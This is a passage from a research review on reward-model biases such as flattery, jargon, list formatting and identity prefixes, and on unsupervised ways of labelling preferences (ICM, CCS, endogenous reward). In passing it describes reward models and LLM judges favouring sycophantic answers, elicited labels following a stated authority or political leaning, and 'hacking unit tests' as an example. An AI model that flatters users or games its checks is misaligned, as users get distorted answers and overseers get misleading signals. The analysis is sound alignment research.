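To test whether reward models go beyond the raters' tastes, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, for example turning a plain remark about healthy blood pressure into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Because any rewriting can introduce other changes, the language model then rewrote the text again without the exaggeration, and the researchers compared the two rewrites.

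For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority. They compared the majority choices with those of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data. The miscalibration rate, which is the share of pairs where the reward model's choice differs from the majority's, averaged 39.4% across the five features.

Reward models and raters disagreed on more than 50% of the pairs testing vagueness and jargon, so reversing the reward models' choices on those pairs would have matched the raters more often. The disagreement rate was lowest for structure, at about 15%, because raters and reward models both nearly always chose the list. If each independently picked the list 90% of the time, they would disagree on only 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A low rate can therefore reflect a strong shared preference for lists, and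 is weak evidence that the reward model can tell when a list is appropriate.

Sycophancy had the opposite pattern. The reward models picked the flattering answer about as often as people did, but not in the same pairs, so they were still substantially miscalibrated. Language models that judged the answers directly, including GPT-4o, chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human raters with such a model to reduce sycophancy may therefore increase it.

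The miscalibration figures probably exaggerate how much bias the reward models add. A reward model is counted as choosing whichever answer it scores higher, however small the difference. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the jargon-heavy answer won 54.4% of the time when only one answer used jargon. A reward model that had learned exactly this mild preference would choose jargon in nearly every pair that differed only in jargon, so it would look far more biased than the raters it learned from. Raters could also declare a tie, which the measure counts as not favouring the exaggerated answer. A reward model that chose that answer was therefore counted as wrong even though the raters had seen no difference.

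But those problems cannot explain everything. On the controlled pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so people tended slightly to choose against features that the reward models favored. Some of that difference may come from differences between the study's participants and the people who labeled the training data, but the rest is bias that the reward models added.

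Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found that a reward model had learned a preference few raters could have expressed directly. They trained the model on upvotes from Reddit's legal advice forum, then added short statements of identity to the start of answers. Given two copies of the same answer, the model preferred the one beginning "I am a woman." to the unaltered one 98.8% of the time. Tiny differences in score could produce such a rate, so the effect on accuracy is more informative. The model normally agreed with the upvotes on 79% of pairs, but agreement fell by 18 percentage points when the sentence was added to the less popular answer.

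This prefix bias varied with the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit data scored answers beginning "I am a woman." above those beginning "I am a man." and those with neither statement, while models trained on HH-RLHF scored answers with neither statement highest. Several base models with different initial biases had similar ones after training on the Reddit data, so Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the data. However, they did not ask anyone to judge the altered answers. Real answers rarely begin this way, and the reward models may have been extrapolating from something else, such as the popularity of answers that mention personal experience.

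Training on comparisons can also shift a reward model from style towards substance. Revel and colleagues measured feature imprint, which is how many points a reward model's score rises when an answer has a given feature and its other labelled features stay the same. Adding HH-RLHF to the OpenAssistant model's training data raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, as intended, and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, though eloquence was still rewarded. When the researchers had a language model change the tone of about 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%.

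### What debiasing achieves

Movva and colleagues used their list of features to correct the preference for unsafe answers in Chatbot Arena. They took pairs in which one answer refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of them so that the refusal won. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the right answer to 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25%, so it had evidently learned to favour unsafe answers. Swapping 1,000 labels raised the score to 46.2% without significantly changing results on other subjects.

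A small fraction of the data therefore caused much of the problem, though the corrected model still failed more than half the safety questions. It also isn't clear that the original labels were mistakes, since the voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answers and may well have meant it. By swapping the labels, the researchers replaced the voters' standard with their own. There are good reasons to do that for toxic requests, but the resulting safety came from the researchers' judgement rather than the voters' comparisons.

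Kumar and colleagues reduced prefix bias by making three copies of each training pair, putting randomly chosen identity statements in front of the answers, and keeping the original label. The statements then no longer predicted the label, so training was less likely to teach the reward model to use them. After this training, prefixes lowered accuracy much less, and accuracy on ordinary pairs barely fell. Training with statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, though by less than training with statements about gender did. The method assumes that the randomized feature should not affect which answer is preferred, which is easier to defend for identity statements than for an answer's length or warmth.

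Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the chosen one. They mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to limit side effects. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark for reward models stayed about the same.

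The average combines very different results for the five features. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had previously favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery less often. Overcorrection is likely with this design because the feature appears only in the losing answer of each new pair, so a reward model can learn that lists are bad in themselves. In the invented example, randomising length across the answers would push the weight on length towards 0, whereas padding only the losing answers could push it below 0 and make the reward model penalise detail that users need.

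### When a taste is a value

Anyone repairing a preference dataset must decide which of the voters' tastes to treat as errors. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *compar:IA*, with more than 250,000 votes collected on a French government website where the public compares chatbots. They regard many of the known biases as tendencies of human judgement rather than annotation errors. They also warn that some voters may not read both answers, or may judge by length, tone or formatting. Bullet points can win a vote because the voter has read both answers and likes that format, which is a preference, or because they look thorough, which is a shortcut.

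Controlled pairs help show whether people prefer lists for their structure or their content. People still chose the list when both answers were meant to have the same content, so they were not choosing lists only because lists tended to contain more. Lists are easier to scan, which helps a reader in a hurry, but a paid rater may be in more of a hurry than the eventual user. Lists also suit instructions better than condolences. A fairer test would ask people to use the answers before choosing between them, for example by following the instructions or explaining the argument to someone else.

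Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, and annotators differed more on this than on any other feature. A reward model that gives each answer one score for all raters will treat that minority's choices as noise. Using up to 16 conversations from an annotator, the researchers adjusted the weight on this feature for that person, which slightly improved predictions of their later choices, by up to 1.1 percentage points of AUC. Such an adjustment carries little risk for formatting, but adjusting for how much each user likes agreement could make a model better at flattering them.

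Warmth is harder to classify because its value depends on the facts. "You have every right to be angry" may be part of a good answer to someone whose friend has betrayed them, but it is flattery if the user has misread a harmless message. A reward model that gives warmth a fixed bonus or a fixed penalty will be wrong in one of these cases. The artifact is rewarding warmth regardless of whether the user is right, so removing it requires judging the user's situation as well as the wording of the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to make that judgement, so their check on the raters already relied on concepts the model had learned.

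## Reward models built without human labels, compared with human-labelled ones

If a language model's own concepts are good enough to check human raters, developers might be able to build the whole reward model from those concepts. The direct test is to train one reward model on human labels and another on the language model's labels for the same answers, then see which judges better. A few groups have run versions of this test, with mixed results, and most relied on human votes to decide which judgement was better.

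### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI came close to this test in 2023, in work on what they called weak-to-strong generalization. They had a small model label data, fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, and asked whether the larger model would copy the mistakes or fall back on its own better understanding. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

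(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy the larger model achieves with correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 70% and the student reaches 66%, the student has recovered six of the ten points between supervisor and ceiling, or 60% of the gap. On the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward model, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap, much less than on ordinary language tasks.

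Pretraining may not have given the larger model a ready concept of what ChatGPT's raters preferred, or the model may have had one and the weak labels pulled it away. Wen and colleagues describe their approach as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak labels.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) starts from unlabelled claims such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", which a base model must mark True or False. It searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

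U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each example, the base model reads all the other examples with their labels and assigns a probability to that example's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as True. The weight α usually starts at 50.

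Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

They give no probabilities, so the ones in this table are invented.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | P | I | U |
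|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

Of the three consistent labellings, the sensible one scores highest because the model learned what "harmless" means during pretraining. Consistency alone could not distinguish it, since a labelling in which lying and cheating are marked harmless is equally consistent. People still contribute by choosing the word "harmless".

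Marking everything True scores even higher in this example, despite four penalty points (the formula counts each contradictory pair twice). Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so at every step their algorithm looks for contradictory pairs and relabels them. Without the consistency rule, the search on their helpfulness data nearly always ended with every item labelled the same.

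Two thousand examples have 2^2000 possible labellings, too many to try them all. The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, repairs any contradictions and recomputes U. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T).

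This rule comes from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that allows bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. The "temperature" T starts at 10 and, on the published schedule, drops to about 1.2 after 2,000 steps. Over those steps, the chance that the search accepts a fall of 5 decreases from about 61% to about 1%. Finally, Wen and colleagues fine-tune the base model on the labels it produced.

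### Why coherent labels might be correct

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a compression-based explanation of why labels that fit together should also be right. It defines the coherence of a set of labels as the log-probability that a model gives to the whole set when it reads them in sequence, each label after the ones before it. A label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to describe and one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, so a more coherent set has a shorter description.

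Statisticians often penalise long descriptions to stop a learner from fitting noise. Qiu and colleagues consider a learner with some correct labels and many unlabelled examples, and compare penalties based on different prior distributions. They prove that the prior closest to the process that generates the correct labels gives the best lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest available prior for language tasks.

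ICM optimises a variant of this quantity in which the model predicts each label from all the others. This changes the score of the labelling in which lying is harmless. When the model predicts the labels in sequence, the claim about lying comes first. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.1, that label adds 3.3 bits, compared with 0.15 bits for "False". In ICM's score, the model predicts the same label after seeing three others that already reverse the usual meaning, so it gives that label a higher probability.

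The theorem applies to values only if pretraining approximates the right process. It probably does if "correct" means what most writers would say, but "correct" could also mean what people would endorse after careful thought, and elicitation's critics dispute that the two are close. The theorem also assumes some correct labels, and Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when coherence works without any.

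### Results on helpful and harmless answers

Wen and colleagues tried ICM on Alpaca, a dataset in which each request comes with two answers. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 2,048 training examples, fine-tuned it on those labels, and tested it on 933 other examples. They treated the majority vote of four human raters as the correct label for each test example. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same model once on the dataset's own labels, each from a single person, and once on labels from GPT-4o, each decided by majority vote over ten attempts.

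| Task | Accuracy with human or golden labels (%) | With GPT-4o's labels | With the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca: more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5 (one person per example) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| TruthfulQA: answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 92.0 (golden) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K: correctness of maths solutions | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Blog posts: which author is male | 80.5 (golden) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

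The lead on Alpaca is 2.5 percentage points, or about 23 test examples. The published margins of error, 0.6 and 0.7 points, cover only the variation between three training runs. If the two models gave different answers on a fifth of the test examples, the choice of examples would add a standard error of about 1.5 points to the difference. A real advantage is therefore likely but not certain. The safer conclusion is that the model's own labels were at least as useful as 2,048 labels from individual people.

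An ablation gives stronger evidence that the model's own labels are useful. To test whether any mostly correct labels would work as well, Wen and colleagues made sets of labels with random errors, exactly as accurate as the model's own, and used each kind as examples in a prompt. The model's own labels worked substantially better. The researchers suspect these labels match the model's understanding of the task more closely.

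If so, the mistakes in the model's labels follow a pattern that the model can reproduce. That helps when there are few examples, because random mistakes obscure the concept. But more data averages out only random mistakes, as with raters' choices, so the advantage seen in the ablation may shrink or reverse on larger datasets.

### Simpler methods and a failed replication

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), a group that included one of the original paper's authors, tried to reproduce ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. Wen's group confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers reported similar trouble. Stopping the search at peak accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because finding the peak requires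 the labels that the method is supposed to do without.

Shrivastava and colleagues confirmed the main finding in a different form. They had the base model label some examples, put these labels in the prompt while it labelled others, and repeated the process, requiring opposite claims to get opposite labels. The resulting labels, used in the prompt, closed 83% to 100% of the accuracy gap between having no examples and having many golden ones. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one point of its accuracy with golden examples. A random label carries no information about helpfulness, so the example can only have shown the model what kind of answer the prompt called for. This is good evidence that the examples elicit an ability the model already has, but it leaves little for the elaborate search to add.

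They also found two flaws in the original comparison. Its prompts ended with a stray space, which probably lowered the base model's starting accuracy because Llama normally treats a space as part of the next word. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the golden labels to decide which answers had to share a label, so the 90.9% did not come from a fully unsupervised method.

Human labels regained the lead when there were more of them. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on golden labels improved by about 10 points on Alpaca and GSM8K. The simple unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to 50–55%. Nobody has reported ICM's performance at that size. Shrivastava and colleagues infer that the larger runs taught the model something new. For maths, that is presumably skill at checking solutions. For Alpaca, it could be a better understanding of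 helpfulness or better prediction of how its raters vote, and accuracy cannot distinguish the two because it is measured against those votes.

The conditions were also favourable, because the datasets were balanced and had no prominent feature to distract the model. On harder datasets, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable technique.

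### Moral judgements

Helpfulness is only partly a moral concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to explicit moral questions, using four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday judgements from Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Fine-tuning on these labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, although the comparison was not perfectly matched because the human-labelled runs started from chat models and the ICM runs from base models.

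On the ETHICS benchmark, ICM raised the smaller Llama's accuracy from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality but only from 52% to 60% on the utilitarian items. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak result to the difficulty of weighing consequences across people. That explanation fits the items poorly, because they ask only which of two experiences is more pleasant. In one pair, a boy either giggles throughout a game of hide-and-seek or is tired enough to nap without whining. The larger Llama reached 82% on the utilitarian items, so small models may have trouble understanding such details.

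Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether models affirm human rights for 213 social identities, with 8,094 statements such as "poor people should have the right to own property". Base models failed on 12.0% of the statements, chat models on 9.9% and ICM's labels on 4.1%. This is the study's most striking result but also its least secure, because the expected answer is always to affirm the right. A method that labelled every statement True would get a perfect score, and ICM drifts into doing this when its consistency rule fails to prevent it. Half the statements also claim that people currently *have* a right, and a model could reasonably reject some of those as false.

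### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues then trained a full assistant. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet judge which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". Production examples are too long to fit in one prompt, so they used a modified ICM that splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, uses that model to relabel the remaining part, and repeats. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on the company's production-grade human labels for the same data, then trained an assistant against each for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

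The researchers graded the assistants by having each answer the prompts in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and scoring the answers with the reward model used in production for Claude 4 Opus. The two assistants had equal average scores. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code. It also learned faster, up to 2.5 times as fast on chat.

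RewardBench also contains pairs of answers in which the better one is known. On these, the unsupervised reward model averaged 79% accuracy, and the human-labelled one was more accurate. The gap was largest on two difficult sets, one for chat and one for maths, where most of the reward models tested were near chance and the human-labelled one reached 66%. When Wen and colleagues cut the number of human labels to 512, the unsupervised model outperformed the human-labelled one by 6%.

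Training with the reward model that was less accurate on difficult chat answers thus produced an assistant that scored better on chat. The two results may be consistent, because an assistant can improve a great deal by learning from the easy distinctions. But the production reward model may also have scored the unsupervised assistant's answers higher for something that has little to do with their quality.

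### What a win over human labels shows

In the blog-post task, the golden label is the author's own statement of gender, so people can guess it wrong. Five annotators averaged about 60%, while the model trained on its own labels reached nearly 80%, so the model had learned something the annotators didn't know. Alpaca's golden labels are themselves votes on which of two answers is more helpful, because there is no equivalent fact to check them against.

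Noisy votes make every method look less accurate than it is. If four raters each independently picked the better answer 75% of the time, and a coin toss broke ties, a reward model that always picked the better answer would match the golden label only 84% of the time. A score of 68% is better than it looks if the ceiling is 84% rather than 100%.

Shared bias is a more serious problem because it can reverse the ranking. If the panel prefers the worse answer in 200 of 1,000 pairs because that answer flatters the user, a reward model that always picks the better answer scores 80%. A model that copies the panel's preferences, including its preference for flattery, but makes random errors in a tenth of the pairs scores 90%, even though it picks the better answer only 74% of the time.

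The Alpaca result therefore shows that a base model's own labels can predict a panel's verdict at least as well as individual raters' labels can, so developers do not need thousands of human labels to reach this accuracy. It doesn't show that the model's labels have fewer of the panel's biases. The model may have avoided the raters' random mistakes, or it may have learned from pretraining what raters tend to like. Testing both reward models on pairs that differ only in length or flattery would help to distinguish these explanations, but Wen and colleagues report no such test.

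The assistants' scores are open to similar doubts. The production reward model that scored them probably shares some biases with the reward model trained on production-grade human labels, which would favour the human-labelled assistant and make the tie more impressive. But the Claude models probably share much of their pretraining, so the scorer may also share biases with the unsupervised reward model. The tie suggests that a company could replace some of its labels without worsening its own metrics. It doesn't show whether users would be better served, which people could find out by using both assistants for real tasks.

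### Is helpfulness linearly readable?

ICM fine-tunes a whole model. A cheaper unsupervised approach leaves the model alone and looks for a direction in its activations. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes each claim in two versions, one ending in "true" and one in "false". It subtracts the average activation of each kind, so that a probe cannot succeed by detecting the last word, and fits a linear probe that assigns the versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The probe minimises

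(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all claims. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second term penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but cost 0.25. No label enters the calculation, so the probe cannot tell which end of its direction means "true".

Wen and colleagues ran CCS on their benchmarks, and it was right 67% of the time on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. These figures are biased upward, because for each benchmark the researchers report the best layer and the better of the two possible directions. That selection could produce 53% by chance alone, since accuracy on 933 examples has a standard error of 1.6 points and a model with 70 billion parameters has dozens of layers to choose from.

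This failure is weak evidence about whether helpfulness is linearly readable, because CCS accepts any direction along which the two versions of a claim get opposite answers. The direction for "prefers the longer answer" meets that condition as well as the one for "prefers the more helpful answer", so a helpfulness direction could exist without CCS finding it.

Other probes have done much better on similar data. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models each pair of chatbot answers twice, once with a sentence naming Choice 1 as better and once with a sentence naming Choice 2. They then subtracted one version's activation from the other's. A supervised probe learned from human labels how to use these differences to predict the better answer, while an unsupervised probe used their first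 principal component. On chatbot comparisons from MT-Bench, both probes matched the majority of human judges with an F1 score of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

With 5,000 labelled examples, supervised probes did better than unsupervised ones on six other datasets. The improvement was larger for judgements of writing, such as coherence, than for common-sense reasoning. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that labels help a probe fit the raters' standard when the judgement is subjective. In one model family, a supervised probe beat fine-tuning the whole model on the same labels, which supports using human labels to find a concept the model has already learned rather than to teach it a new one.

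But all of these models had been through post-training, and most had probably learned from human preferences, so the probes may have detected what raters had taught the models. Neither group tested what pretraining supplies by fitting a supervised probe to base Llama's activations on the same Alpaca pairs. If that probe scored well above 53%, the poor result would be due to CCS.

### Probability as a reward

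In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a reward that requires no labels, search or probe. They argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward.

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate next token and gives each candidate a probability proportional to e^logit. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function similarly scores each action by its immediate reward plus the value of what can follow. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Li and colleagues show that one established version of this method fits its Q-function by maximising the same quantity as next-token prediction, so a trained language model's logits are already a solution.

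The reward for a single token is then its Q-value minus the value V of the position it leads to, where V is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over all candidates. With the scaling constant set to 1, this equals

r = log(probability of the token) + V(before) − V(after)

When the token rewards are summed over a whole answer, each V(after) cancels the V(before) of the next token. The only value term left is that of the prompt, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. The reward therefore ranks answers purely by the probability the model assigns them.

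Using an answer's total log-probability as the reward favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token answer has a log-probability of −13.9 and a 60-token answer has one of −41.6. This reward would replace human raters' bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones.

The larger problem is that Li and colleagues infer value from probability by assuming that the writers of the training text act nearly optimally. Inverse reinforcement learning can recover what an expert wants only if the expert acts this way. The assumption is a tolerable approximation for maths textbooks, but people also write threats, propaganda and bad advice, often skilfully, and each writer may be close to optimal for a different purpose. A single reward fitted to all of them measures how typical an answer is. If half of all people believe a misconception, its endogenous reward will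 be about as high as the truth's.

The accompanying theory also guarantees little. Li and colleagues show that the true and recovered preference probabilities differ by at most Hε/2, where H is the number of tokens in an answer and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. For a 500-token answer and an error of only 0.01, this bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. *LC-ERD* (2026) claims to remove this ambiguity by selecting the reward with the smallest norm, but there is no reason to think that the smallest reward that fits the text is the one that reflects human values.

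The main result looks better than this theory would suggest. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, the endogenous reward scored 70.2%. The best of four reward models trained on preference data scored 70.1%, and the best alternative that needed no training scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward's widest lead was on chat, where it scored 84.7%, compared with 71.2% for the next best model.

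However, the model in that experiment was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been through post-training. Taking logarithms of the formula for a policy trained with RLHF gives

log policy(y|x) = log base(y|x) + r(x, y)/β + constant

If preference training shaped the model, its log-probabilities already contain a learned human-preference reward. The 70.2% is therefore no evidence about pretraining alone.

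Li and colleagues used a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to test the reward in training. Its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. If the reward is the base model's own log-probability, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the base model's probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With their β of 0.01, the exponent is 101, so in theory an answer twice as probable as another becomes about 10^30 times as probable. Making probable answers even more probable can help in maths, where the most probable answer is often right, though Wen and colleagues caution that Qwen models improve on such benchmarks even when the rewards are random. On a moral question, such training would make the model almost certain to give an opinion that was previously only common.

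Even after a model has learned from preferences, log-probability is a fragile measure of what it learned. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of reward models on the same comparisons. One model in each pair scored answers with a linear layer on the activations, and the other scored them by how much training had raised their log-probability. The linear version was usually more accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but not when they changed the subject to maths or code. They attribute the difference to the log-probability version's greater dependence on exact wording, because raising one answer's probability may not raise that of another answer with the same meaning.

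Li and colleagues warn that training a model on rewards derived from its own predictions could amplify the biases it learned from text. They suggest periodically correcting the model with a small amount of high-quality human feedback.

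## When unsupervised elicitation finds the wrong concept

Labels that a base model produces for itself are free of a tired rater's mistakes, but they can measure the wrong concept. A base model represents many features of a text, and a method without human labels has to settle on one. It tends to settle on the most salient feature, the one by which the model most readily groups the examples. If the developer wanted a different feature, the labels will still be consistent and confident even though they measure something else. Salience biases elicited labels as shared tastes bias raters' choices, and collecting more data does not average out either bias.

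In the simplest case, Wen and colleagues tested their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), on pairs of poems where they always preferred the one that mentioned the sun. ICM stayed at chance, although the base model can surely tell whether a poem contains the word "sun". No method could have guessed this preference from the task description alone, so the result only shows a limit of unsupervised elicitation. It is more worrying when the developer names a concept the model has already learned and the method still returns a different one.

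### Why coherence does not single out a concept

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give confident, opposite answers to a claim and its denial. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can do this perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 for the claim and 0 for its denial when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms of its CCS loss would be zero, so a probe that tracks truth could not score better.

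The proof does not show that CCS will learn an arbitrary feature. A linear probe can only learn features that the activations encode linearly, and which of these it learns depends on the model, the prompt and the details of training. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added a randomly chosen word, "Banana" or "Shed", to each prompt for a set of film reviews. Unsupervised probes that had identified positive reviews well then did no better than chance. Principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did CCS in many runs.

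In a more natural version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her randomly chosen opinion of each one. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. Logistic regression with correct labels still worked well, so the model's activations still contained the information about the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs at all, since a probe could get the same result by checking whether the prompt used the same word, "positive" or "negative", twice.

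Another experiment made that shortcut impossible. The task was to identify the topic of a text. Worked examples in the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt did not give her answer for the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave the answer Alice would have given on texts about companies and did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answers.

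Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in methods that replace CCS, because the beliefs of a simulated person are coherent too. A model can better predict internet text if it has features for what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. These beliefs include moral codes. A strict Victorian clergyman's moral judgements are about as consistent with one another as a modern secular liberal's, so coherence alone gives no reason to prefer either. When they announced their results, Farquhar and colleagues estimated a more than 95% chance that CCS would not directly help with alignment, and about a 70% chance that consistency-based methods in general would not.

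Wen and colleagues reply that ICM avoids the problem by also requiring each label to be predictable from the others. This excludes features the model cannot learn from examples, perhaps including the number of letters, but not features it learns more easily than the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives each label a probability of 0.75 when the labels follow the correctness of a maths solution, and 0.95 when they follow a professor's opinion stated in the prompt. Over 200 examples, the log-probabilities sum to about −58 for correctness and −10 for the professor's opinion. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction, so ICM scores the professor's labels much higher. In the compression terms of Qiu and colleagues, the professor's labels take 0.07 bits each to describe and the correct ones 0.42.

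The same arithmetic suggests that elicitation is least reliable on difficult questions. When a model is less sure of the right answers, those answers are harder to predict from one another, so elicitation is more likely to find a cruder feature instead.

### Tests with competing features

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on datasets with a competing feature. They fitted probes with CCS and PCA, and used bootstrapping, the repeated self-labelling that Shrivastava and colleagues had tried as a substitute for ICM that takes far less compute. They did not run ICM. They also trained a probe on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would also work on harder material.

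The model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without post-training. Each question in the maths dataset GSM8K came with one right and one wrong solution. For the sycophancy test, the prompt also included "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

| Dataset | Concept asked for | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
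| GSM8K | Correct solution | A professor's stated answer | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| LIAR (political statements) | Factual correctness | Political leaning | All methods except PCA ensembles matched political leaning better |
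| Civil Comments (comments on news) | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All methods except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well or better |

Because the professor was right half the time, a 10-point fall in accuracy understates how often a method followed him. If a method's accuracy fell from 75% without the cue to 65% with it, and for each pair it either copied the professor or judged as before, it copied him in 40% of the pairs.

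Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage than punctuation or tense because it is more salient to the model. That is plausible, but they have no measure of salience apart from the damage itself. Unlike an exclamation mark, the opinion is also evidence. Professors are usually right about school arithmetic, so a model that is unsure has some reason to defer. On moral questions, where text is full of the opinions of respected people, it would be harder to say when deference stops being reasonable. Raters tend to reward answers that agree with the user, and a developer who replaces their labels with elicited ones may get labels that agree with whichever authority the prompt mentions.

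The LIAR result is harder to explain away, because the labels followed political leaning, which was uncorrelated with correctness in this dataset. A small model will not know whether many politicians' claims are true, which would explain poor accuracy but not why the labels followed leaning. The evidence from Civil Comments is somewhat weaker, because a comment can be both toxic and sexually explicit, so the two sets of correct labels may overlap.

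These tests also favored the unsupervised probes because the researchers, like Wen and colleagues, picked the end of each direction that scored better, which a developer without labels could not do. Such a developer might find the right direction for moral wrongness and still reward the wrong end of it.

Canavan and colleagues also varied how many of the GSM8K training solutions were correct. CCS and PCA did about as well as on a balanced set, or better, when all the solutions were wrong, but significantly worse when all were right. The first result is surprising because, if every solution is wrong, every version ending in "true" is a false statement, so subtracting the average of those versions should remove the information about truth along with the last word. A developer who wants to elicit "harmful" from a collection of mostly harmless answers cannot know how unbalanced the collection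 is without labelling some of it.

### Moral questions without an agreed answer

The experiment closest to moral judgement mixed the maths solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. This time Canavan and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They wanted each method to give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to the political claims. They measured success as

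relative confidence = ½Var(maths) / [½Var(maths) + ½Var(politics) + ¼(difference in means)²]

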